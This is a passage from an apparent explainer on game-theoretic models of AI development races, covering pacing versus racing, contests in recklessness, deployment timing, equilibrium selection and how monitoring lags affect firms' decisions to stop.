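Pacing is worth more than racing when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. The upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*, the amount a firm gives up by slowing alone. This is larger because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The limits differ by (1 − *g*)*β*, so there is a middle range only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If *β* were zero, a firm would lose no more by slowing alone than by slowing together, so there would be no coordination problem.

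Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The limits are then 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms would prefer joint pacing, but either outcome is stable.

The example does not fix the length of its time unit. If one unit is ten years, racing together raises profits by about 10% a year, pacing raises them by about 5%, and the two limits correspond to a risk of disaster of about 5% and 10% a year. If one unit is a single year, racing together multiplies profits by 2.7 every year, and pacing becomes worthwhile only when racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within the year. The faster profits grow, the more dangerous the race has to be before firms would want to slow down, even if they all did so together.

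### Why the same payoffs can support both sides

Much of the dispute about the prisoner's dilemma comes down to whether the firms can respond to each other. Take the simplest version of the example, with a hazard of 0.9 everywhere above the safety threshold, and suppose that each firm must choose at the start between racing forever and pacing forever. The model's profit formula gives these values, with A's first:

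| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma of Dasdan's theorem. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once. A firm therefore can't get 0.417 by racing alone, because that payoff requires the rival to keep pacing forever while falling further behind. If a firm breaks away, both firms race, and its payoff drops from 0.400 to 0.345.

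The same comparison works at other hazards:

| Hazard | If the first choice is final | If firms can respond at once |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock | Racing is stable |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 1 | Assurance game | Pacing is stable, but always racing is not |

Whether the firms face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the profits, the danger, and whether rivals would notice in time if one firm abandoned restraint. Any delay gives that firm a lead, which moves the situation back towards a prisoner's dilemma.

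Dasdan says that a verifiable voluntary pause of at least twelve months by the major developers would refute the theory. The absence of such a pause is much weaker evidence for the theory, because firms in the middle range would also keep racing once they had started, even though none would have wanted to race alone.

### What it costs to slow down first

Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and leads its rival by 0.1, a distance the rival can cover in 0.1 units of time at full speed. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of the slowdown depends on what the rival does next.

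| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader races from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows, and the rival keeps racing after drawing level | 0.340 |
| The leader slows, and both pace after the rival draws level | 0.370 |

In the second row, the leader avoids the risk for a while but gives up its lead and then enters the same race as before. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the first two values as 0.3448 and 0.3396. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing against a rival that always races. The third value follows from their formula for a leader that waits.

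By slowing down, the leader loses about 0.005 if the rival races on and gains about 0.025 if the rival paces. Slowing down is therefore the better bet if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace after drawing level. That is far less than the 71% that two developers needed in the simple assurance game, where a developer that restrained alone got nothing. Here the leader can try restraint and go back to racing if the rival races on.

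A larger lead makes it less attractive for the leader to wait for its rival to catch up, because the leader has to wait longer and give up more. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm with a lead of more than about 0.29 will race forever, even if it is sure that the rival would pace after catching up. In this model, a close race makes cooperation easier if the firms can see each other's progress, whereas Askell and colleagues expected it to make cooperation harder.

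Whether racing or restraint is stable also depends on how far the firms are from the safety threshold. Two level firms that have already passed it would have to pause until safety research catches up, earning less and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime. With the same constant hazard, pausing is worthwhile for them only if it takes less than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months if a unit is ten years. If it would take longer, both firms keep racing even under the pacing rule, so an agreement to pace can come too late even for firms that trust each other completely.

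### Faster safety research, patience and threats

Faster safety research favours pacing because it lets careful firms grow faster. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit rates, the outcomes are:

| Speed of safety research, *g* | Lower limit | Upper limit | Result at a hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

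When the hazard rises gradually with distance from the threshold, faster safety research also has an opposing effect. It makes a race less dangerous, because capabilities pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first as long as the hazard does not rise at an accelerating rate. But it can keep racing stable no matter how close safety research comes to the maximum speed of development, because racing adds little danger when capabilities advance only slightly faster than safety.

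Pacing is more attractive to patient firms when the hazard grows during a race. An impatient firm cares mostly about the early stretch, when capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety, while a patient one gives more weight to the dangerous later stretch. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the two limits.

Firms can also sustain pacing with the kind of threat used in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. The threat is credible only if racing is a firm's best response to the other's racing, even though it exposes both to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that this holds if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. The threat then sustains permanent pacing if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing at every capability level they will reach.

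In the example, the relative value of pacing and racing is the same at every capability level, so the condition needs checking only once. The condition is harder to meet if profits would jump when capability passed some point, as people who expect a decisive advantage believe. Near that point, racing together might be worth more than pacing, and if this is true anywhere on the path, pacing cannot be permanent.

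Firms can also cooperate in ways that are unsafe. If profits grow fast enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two firms alternate, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they do so by running ahead of the safety threshold. An agreement between companies to limit competition could therefore be stable and profitable without removing the danger.

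### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If one of them thinks it is 0.3 rather than 0.9, that firm values a joint race at 0.435 and joint pacing at 0.400, so it will race even though its rival is more cautious. The firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and face no risk as long as they stay on it. If pacing left a hazard of 0.4, it would be worth no more than racing at 0.9. In the example, pacing has to remove at least 0.5 of the hazard to be worthwhile, however high the hazard is to begin with.

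People disagree about how much risk a slowdown removes. According to *Against racing to AGI*, advocates of racing often argue that researchers need more capable systems to study and work with, so slower development would also slow safety research. If they are right, the threshold would fall back when the firms paced, and pacing would give up more growth for less protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that slower development gives researchers more time with each generation of systems, and that many necessary safeguards, such as laws and agreements between states, do not depend on better AI. The model includes neither effect, because it assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

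The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits for good also favours restraint. Suppose instead that a disaster cut profits by a fixed share and the race then continued without further disasters. In the example, joint pacing would be worth more than joint racing only if the cut exceeded about 64%. A firm that expected to keep half its profits after a disaster, perhaps because a government would rescue it or the victims could not sue, would prefer joint racing.

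Who bears the disaster also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each player bears only the risk it builds up itself, so a safe player is protected whatever the other does. If the disaster is shared, a firm that slows down while an equally advanced rival races on gets no protection, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. For the same reason, a third firm that raced regardless would keep the danger rising even if the other two slowed down. Sharing the risk gives each firm a stronger reason to want its rivals to slow down, but a weaker reason to slow down alone.

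Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, changes two of these assumptions. In its model, firms cannot restart once they have stopped, and the risk disappears as soon as all have stopped. Even if each firm can see what the other is doing, they may develop further than a single firm without competitors would, but no further than a firm that wrongly believed its rival's technology would stay where it was.

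Finally, neither firm cares about harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took some account of wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain. Without such concern, trust between the firms is not always enough to prevent a dangerous race. For example, at a disaster hazard of 0.3, or about 3% a year if a unit of time is ten years, both firms prefer the race, as in deadlock. Outsiders who find that risk unacceptable would have to change the firms' payoffs to stop them from racing.

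## How one reckless developer and the number of competitors change the outcome

In the ten-firm example, if one firm adopts the risky capability, the other nine still do better by holding back (8.5 each) than by following (5.5), because each adopter adds only its own part of the harm. In the two-firm pacing model, by contrast, the danger depends only on the firm that is further ahead. If the same is true of ten firms, one reckless developer can expose everyone to the full danger even if the other nine hold back.

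A small change to the example shows the effect. The first adopter now creates all the danger, and later adopters add none. An adopter still gets 6 − 0.5*k* when *k* rivals have adopted. A firm that holds back gets 10 if no rival has adopted and 4 − 0.5*k* if any have.

| Adopting rivals | A firm that adopts | Holds back, each adopter adds harm | Holds back, first adopter creates the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
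| 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

General restraint and general adoption are both still equilibria. But once one firm adopts, each of the others now gains 2 by following, because holding back loses them customers and no longer prevents anything. Returning to restraint is also harder. It used to take six firms restraining together to make the rest want to join, and now it takes nine. If the tenth firm will adopt whatever happens, restraint cannot last among the others.

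The version that fits AI depends on the danger. Fraud and job losses probably grow with each adopter, but a single system that escaped its developer's control could threaten everyone, however careful the other developers were.

### A contest in recklessness

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who each develop a version of the same risky technology and choose how loosely to restrict it. For AI, looser restrictions could mean letting a system do more on its own. If any player's looseness exceeds a critical level that nobody knows in advance, all the players suffer a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest choice.

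If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player *i* wins with probability

*x*ᵢ^*α* / (*x*₁^*α* + … + *x*_N^*α*),

where *x* is a player's looseness, *N* is the number of players and *α* is the sensitivity of the contest. Against one rival, a player who is 10% looser wins 55% of the time if *α* is 2, and 95% of the time if *α* is 30.

Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing the contest, and *π* for winning, where *π* can differ between players. A player with a *π* of 1 would be indifferent between losing for certain and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss. His example of a very low *π* is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who learned that an atomic bomb might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. Compton's first reaction was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis",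 which corresponds to a *π* of zero. He later said he would accept a risk of up to about three in a million, which implies a *π* above zero.

A player that is stricter than another could loosen its restrictions to the other's level and win more often without adding to the risk. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody chooses at random, all players are equally loose, even if they value the prize very differently. Everyone being as loose as possible is always an equilibrium, because a player that tightened its restrictions alone would win less often and make nobody safer.

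A safer equilibrium is possible only if no player wants to exceed the common level. The player with the highest *π* has the most to gain from exceeding it, so if that player prefers to stay at that level, everyone else does too. The most reckless player's preferences alone therefore decide whether the level is stable.

That player compares two effects of a slight loosening. Its chance of winning rises at the rate *α*(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*x*), and each unit of that chance is worth *π*. The risk of catastrophe rises too, and a catastrophe would cost it 1 plus the *π*/*N* that it can expect from the contest. Comparing the two gives Polborn's necessary condition for an equilibrium:

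[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × [*απ*/(1 + *π*/*N*)] ≤ *ε*(*x*).

The left side measures the temptation to loosen. On the right, *ε* is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when looseness rises by 1%. For example, *ε* is 2 if a 1% rise in looseness lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, *ε* equals *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. The condition then gives the lowest risk that can be stable. The table sets *π* to 1 for every player and *α* to 2.

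| Players | Left side | Lowest stable risk | Each player's payoff | Payoff if all kept the risk near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 25% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 21% | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 14% | −0.06 | 0.10 |

The condition covers only small loosenings. With ten players, one of them would benefit from a larger loosening at the risk level the condition gives, but accounting for this raises the lowest stable risk only from 14.1% to 14.3%.

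If all ten players have a *π* of 0.1, a risk of about 2% can be stable. If one of them has a *π* of 1 instead, the lowest stable risk rises to 14%, and the nine cautious players accept it too.

Even players who fear catastrophe far more than they want the prize can end up taking large risks. When two players both have a *π* of 0.1, the lowest stable risk is about 7% if *α* is 3, but 42% if *α* is 30. Above some value of *α*, maximum looseness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize.

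Risk levels above the lowest stable one can also be stable. Suppose two players are at 25% and one loosens to 40% by mistake. If the other follows before the first returns to 25%, neither will want to tighten alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that when the least careful person determines everyone's protection, people will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn notes that they are sure to do so if they move one after another, but when they compete for a prize, even the best equilibrium can be dangerous.

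Players who can watch and respond to each other may do better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that their upper limit on how far firms develop holds for any number of firms. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last one still active would also prefer to stop. The argument requires every firm to be rational and known to be rational, and it fails if one firm will never stop.

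### Why more players can lower the risk

Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case, tied with three in the table, which contradicts the usual economics of externalities. A factory owner who shares a polluted lake with more people bears a smaller part of the damage, and so pollutes more. In a catastrophe that kills every player, each player loses its own life no matter how many others die, so its share of the harm does not shrink as the number of players grows.

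The gain from being slightly looser shrinks as rivals are added, because a small advantage often decides a contest against one rival but rarely decides one against nine. However, each player in a more crowded contest also expects a smaller share of the prize and so has less to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages looseness. Polborn's result holds for any *π* up to 1, and that limit keeps this second effect small. With a *π* of 10 and an *α* of 2, the left side of the condition peaks at four players instead of two.

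The result also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. Two players with a *π* of 0.1 can sustain a risk of less than 5% if *α* is 2. If a third joins with a *π* of 1, the lowest stable risk is 25%. The more companies can build a dangerous system, the more likely it is that one of them cares little about the danger. Adding companies could therefore easily raise the risk in practice, even if Polborn is right about identical players.

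### Why more players can raise it

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) began this line of models. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, while losing teams do no harm, however careless they were.

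A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for the enmity between teams. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount *δ* raises a team's chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely by *δ*, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance at

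*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *e* and *μ* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The number of players has the opposite effect in Polborn's model because the two models differ in whose carelessness affects the risk. A player in Polborn's contest who goes beyond the common level certainly raises the risk, and gains less from doing so as more players join. In the race, the gain from cutting corners stays the same as more teams join, but each team becomes less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

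Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, in which adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, so that capability counts for much more than cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When *μ* is 1, adding teams raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%.

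They were more surprised to find that information about capabilities could increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot use what they know to reward a rival for being careful.

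*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, co-authored by Polborn, also finds that having more firms increases the danger. When the same total resources are spread over more firms in its model, a larger share goes into speed instead of safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier contest model, by contrast, the only downside of restrictions is reduced competitive strength, and an extra player takes no resources away from anyone's safety work.

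Polborn's conclusion therefore changes because the assumptions change, and neither set of assumptions fits AI exactly. AI companies already compete for customers with products that coexist, as in the contest, but the race is the better description if the first company to reach AGI takes nearly everything. A fixed pool of resources fits a shortage of chips or skilled researchers, but a newcomer with its own investors adds to the pool instead of dividing it.

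In the model of speed and safety, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, the extra resources can lower the risk because some of the money goes into safety, but when there are many, they can raise it. This is one reason the researchers consider consolidation and a cautious public developer as well as limits on computing power.

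### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Extra resources become harmful at the same critical market size above which firms race despite a negative expected value. To see how such a race can arise, take an example with invented numbers, in which reaching AGI carries a 30% chance of a disaster where every firm loses 1, and otherwise one firm, chosen at random, gets a prize worth 1. Each firm's expected value is 0.7/2 − 0.3, or 0.05, with two firms, but 0.7/3 − 0.3, or about −0.07, with three, so all three would prefer that nobody built AGI.

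But if one of the three drops out while the other two continue, it still faces the 30% risk and has no chance of the prize. Its expected payoff is then −0.3, so it does better to race.

Making the disaster worse would not change the firm's decision. If it lowered the firm's payoff by 10 instead of 1, the firm's expected payoff would be about −2.77 from racing and −3 from dropping out, so racing would still be better by 0.23. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out when players compare their options, so making it larger does not deter them.

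The cancellation occurs only if the firm's decision doesn't affect the risk. In Polborn's contest, the size of the catastrophe still matters to a player considering going beyond the common level, because that would raise the risk, but it doesn't matter to a player that is stricter than its rivals. Warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be should therefore most influence a developer that thinks its own choices affect the risk, and have little influence on one that thinks somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway.

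This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A firm that would lose by slowing down alone can gain from a rule that slows everybody. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that calls for industry-wide rules need not be "solely" acts of public-minded restraint. He said common limits also relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

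Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh offer a less flattering explanation, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Both explanations could be true, because if fewer competitors make the race safer, a rule that keeps newcomers out could reduce the danger and also enrich the firms that asked for it. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about its motives, but it suggests that the company would gain more from shared limits than it would lose.

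### Deploying too early, or waiting for a rival to try

Competition can also make firms wait longer than they would if they acted together. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can deploy an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that deploys a safe product first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later. The firms' products may share flaws, perhaps because both build on similar models.

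Take a case in which the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period for the whole market, an unsafe one costs 1 in liability, and the two periods count equally. If private tests always detect an unsafe product, deploying early teaches the firms nothing they could not learn by waiting, so together they earn most if both wait. With a first-mover share of 65%, their expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

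| | B waits | B deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.158, 0.193 |
| **A deploys now** | 0.193, 0.158 | 0.175, 0.175 |

This is an assurance game, partly because two firms that deploy together split the expected first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out" (FOMO). It exists here for first-mover shares between about 61% and 72%. Below that range both firms wait, and above it they face a prisoner's dilemma.

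Firms are more tempted to deploy early when their products carry similar risks. If the risks were independent, both products would be safe less often, so a firm would less often need its early lead to hold off a rival. With a first-mover share of 75%, early deployment is the only equilibrium if the risks are identical, but waiting is also an equilibrium if they are independent.

The opposite problem appears when private tests are less reliable. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. If one firm deploys and the other waits, the first can expect to earn 0.04, while the second learns from the result and can expect 0.16. Their combined 0.20 is more than the roughly 0.14 they would earn if both waited. But a firm that goes first gives up about 0.07 for 0.04, so neither wants to, and no trial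 takes place.

A firm that holds back may therefore be waiting for a rival to take the risk, and would adopt as soon as the rival's product turned out to be safe. The rival's adoption can also reduce the firm's immediate gain from adopting, as in the earlier case where some firms adopt and the rest stay out, so there may be no tipping point.

Deployment that is too low to maximize the firms' joint profits may still be best for everyone else. When harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is generally best for neither firm to deploy in the first period, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones. Their case for a trial also depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. If the first failure were the catastrophe in Polborn's model, neither firm would survive to learn from it.

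## Monitoring, trust and the decision to stop first

A developer that holds back is betting on what its rivals will do, and the bet gets worse as their number grows. With the payoffs in the two-developer table, restraint is the better choice only if the rival restrains with a probability of at least 5/7, or about 71%. Now suppose that there are *n* developers and that a single adopter spoils the outcome for all who restrain. A developer then has to be 71% sure that every one of its rivals will restrain. If they decide independently and each restrains with probability *q*, the condition is

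*q*^(*n* − 1) ≥ 5/7.

| Developers | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |

With ten developers, a 4% chance that any given rival will adopt is enough to make adoption the better choice.

The problem may be easier than this if rivals' decisions are linked. AI companies read much of the same research and face similar pressures, so restraint by one makes restraint by the others more likely. If nine rivals always all made the same choice, 71% confidence that they would show restraint would be enough.

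### Which equilibrium doubt favours

In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare equilibria when players are unsure what others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better reply to a rival who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a rival, the expected payoffs in the two-developer table are 5 for restraint and 6.5 for adoption. Adoption is therefore risk dominant, even though mutual restraint gives both developers twice the payoff of mutual adoption. According to van Damme and Carlsson's *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), Harsanyi and Selten still gave priority to the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, though they knew this was hard to justify.

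*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), by the same two economists, gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome when players observe the payoffs with small errors. Suppose that adoption is worth *b* more than the table shows, whatever the rival does, and that each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *b*. If *b* is above 2, adoption is better even if the rival restrains. If *b* is below −5, restraint is better even if the rival adopts. Between these values, both equilibria exist.

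Suppose a developer estimates *b* at just under 2. Its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival's estimate is above 2, in which case the rival will certainly adopt. That chance is enough to make the developer adopt too. A developer with a slightly lower estimate can work this out, so it expects any rival with a higher estimate to adopt, and it adopts as well. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates, down to −1.5, where restraint and adoption are equally good against a rival who is equally likely to do either. Matching reasoning for restraint starts at −5 and runs up to the same point. In the original table *b* is 0, which is above −1.5, so both developers adopt, however small their errors.

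Two potential adopters may both be almost certain that mutual restraint would be better, but neither can be sure what the other believes about its beliefs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that this kind of uncertainty can lead people to a bad outcome even when they would all gain if everyone refrained, as in a bank run. They also mention a link to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack, where a small doubt about the other side can have large consequences.

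With more than two players, the same reasoning leads each to act as if every possible number of cooperating rivals were equally likely. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains *k* − 4 by adopting when *k* rivals have adopted. If every *k* from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the average gain is 0.5, so the theory narrowly predicts adoption. It would predict restraint if the tipping point were five adopting rivals instead of four. Restraint is much harder to support if a single adopter is enough to remove its benefits. Each developer would then act as if the chance that all its rivals restrain were 1/*n*, or 10% for ten developers, while the payoffs in the two-developer table require 71% for restraint.

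The result depends on the kind of doubt. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider stag hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting a tempting hare. Cooperation can then survive if it is likely enough that nobody meets one, the same calculation as in the table of confidence levels. Doubt about a shared danger is closer to their main model, since a developer that finds the danger small has reason to think its rivals do too. Doubt about whether a rival's chief executive privately needs money is closer to the case with the hares.

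Later work has made the prediction more general but less secure. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small errors leave a single outcome in games with any number of players and actions, but which outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin list criticisms, including that public information, such as market prices, can bring back several equilibria. From a public statement, each listener also learns what the others have heard, and Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets react strongly when a central bank repeats what everybody knew. A warning about AI that all developers hear together might therefore encourage more restraint than the same warning given to each in private.

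Risk dominance only roughly predicts what people choose in experiments. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants in total. After eight rounds, the share choosing to cooperate ranged from 0% to 90% in games where cooperation was not the risk-dominant choice. A better predictor was the highest probability of the other player defecting at which cooperation was still the better choice. For restraint in the two-developer table, that probability is 2/7, or about 29%.

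The three economists also had students play sixteen such games side by side, with new partners in every round. Two of the games had payoffs on either side of those in the two-developer table. In both, just over half the students cooperated in the first round, but only 21% and 36% did so in the fifteenth. Students who played one game at a time cooperated more, and in one case cooperation grew to high levels even though it was not risk dominant. Unlike the heads of AI companies, the participants could not talk to each other before choosing, so these results may understate how much the companies could cooperate. Group size matters too, according to experiments cited in *Group size as selection device*.

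### Stopping in full view of a rival

In all these games, the players choose without seeing what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms instead watch each other and decide when to stop for good. As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and the hazard depends on the more advanced firm. Unlike in that model, the hazard falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

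If its rival has stopped, a firm gains *α* by continuing but risks all its future profits, so it stops when the hazard reaches *α*. When two firms can observe each other's actions immediately and each knows the other is rational, neither continues past that point, because either can safely stop first, knowing the other will then stop too.

The firms still go further than they would like. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, joint progress raises each firm's profits at a rate of only 0.25, so both would be better off if they stopped together when the hazard reached 0.25. But a firm whose rival stopped would carry on until the hazard reached 0.5. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma between those two hazard levels and in an assurance game above 0.5, and being able to see each other clearly solves only the assurance game.

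### When news travels slowly

Suppose now that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. The news arrives at a constant rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger persists because its rival is still making progress.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a discount rate *r* of 0.1, a constant hazard *λ* of 1, and the same *α* and *β* as before. The hazard is already above *α*, so each firm would stop at once if it knew that the other had. Per unit of current profit, the outcomes are worth:

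- both stop now: 1/*r* = 10
- both race forever: 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) = 1/0.85, or about 1.18
- one stops and the other never does: 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) = 1/1.35, or about 0.74 to the firm that stops.

A firm that stops first against a rival that races until it hears the news gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how fast the news travels. This beats racing forever when

*ω* > *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

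The critical average lag is therefore 15 units of time. If news takes longer than that on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to cause a disaster eventually. Stopping together at the start is also an equilibrium, but a firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop first.

A lag of 15 is extremely long in this example. While one firm races, the average wait for a disaster is one unit of time, so the news would arrive before a disaster only one time in sixteen. Stopping first is still worth trying because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race. The requirement is stricter when firms are less patient and the danger is smaller. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.6, the critical lag falls to about 2.3, and the news has to arrive before the disaster about 42% of the time.

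When news travels faster than the critical rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would rather stop second, because the firm that holds out keeps gaining on its rival until it learns that the rival has stopped. This advantage shrinks as news gets faster. With an average lag of 0.01, stopping second is worth only about 0.075 more than stopping first, while each unit of time in which both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by 7.5, so neither can gain by holding out for much longer than the lag.

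### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that if it stopped and its rival found out, the rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The label is harsher than necessary, because a developer that sincerely thought the danger was tiny wouldn't stop either.

Two rational firms can now agree to stop together at a set time, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. A firm that has agreed to a joint stop may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The next table gives the value of each choice in the example with a hazard of 1.

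| Choice | Rational rival, average lag 4 | Rational rival, average lag 2 | Rational rival, average lag 0.5 | Rival that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop together as agreed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Race until there is proof that the rival stopped | 4.12 | 5.45 | 8.08 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 2.19 | 3.24 | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

A firm that stops loses 0.44 if its rival never stops. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting for proof more attractive, because it arrives sooner and the firm runs less risk while it waits. Better monitoring can therefore undermine an agreement to stop together.

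For each lag, the formulas give the lowest probability of a rational rival at which each way of stopping can work:

| Average lag | Stopping together | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

When firms take an average of 2 periods of time to learn that a rival has stopped, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. Below 8.7%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17%, they may stop together immediately or race forever, but neither will stop first. Above 17%, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to keep racing until it learns of the stop, which limits how often two rational firms can end up racing forever. At 50%, they do so at most 4.4% of the time in any equilibrium.

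The middle zone disappears when the average news lag is below about 1.1. Stopping first then takes less trust than stopping together, so an agreement that names one firm to go first can work where a simultaneous stop would fail.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which faster news does harm. The odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The detection rate measures how quickly the firms learn of each other's decisions. If it is below about 0.43, the firms can stop together. Above that rate, each would rather wait for proof, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a rate of about 1.79, so between the two rates every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

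The range of trust in which faster news can do this kind of harm depends on the payoffs. In this example, the harm occurs only when the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%, and a chance of 8% sounds too low to matter much in practice. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.6, as before, the range is about 57% to 70%, a level of trust that cautious competitors might plausibly have in each other. In that case, even instant news would make stopping first worthwhile only if the rival was at least 27% likely to be rational, compared with 5% in the original example.

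These results also assume that the danger ends when the last firm stops. If it stays at the level it has reached, stopping no longer protects the profits a firm already has. It only prevents the hazard from rising further, and a firm stops when

*α* ≤ *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*),

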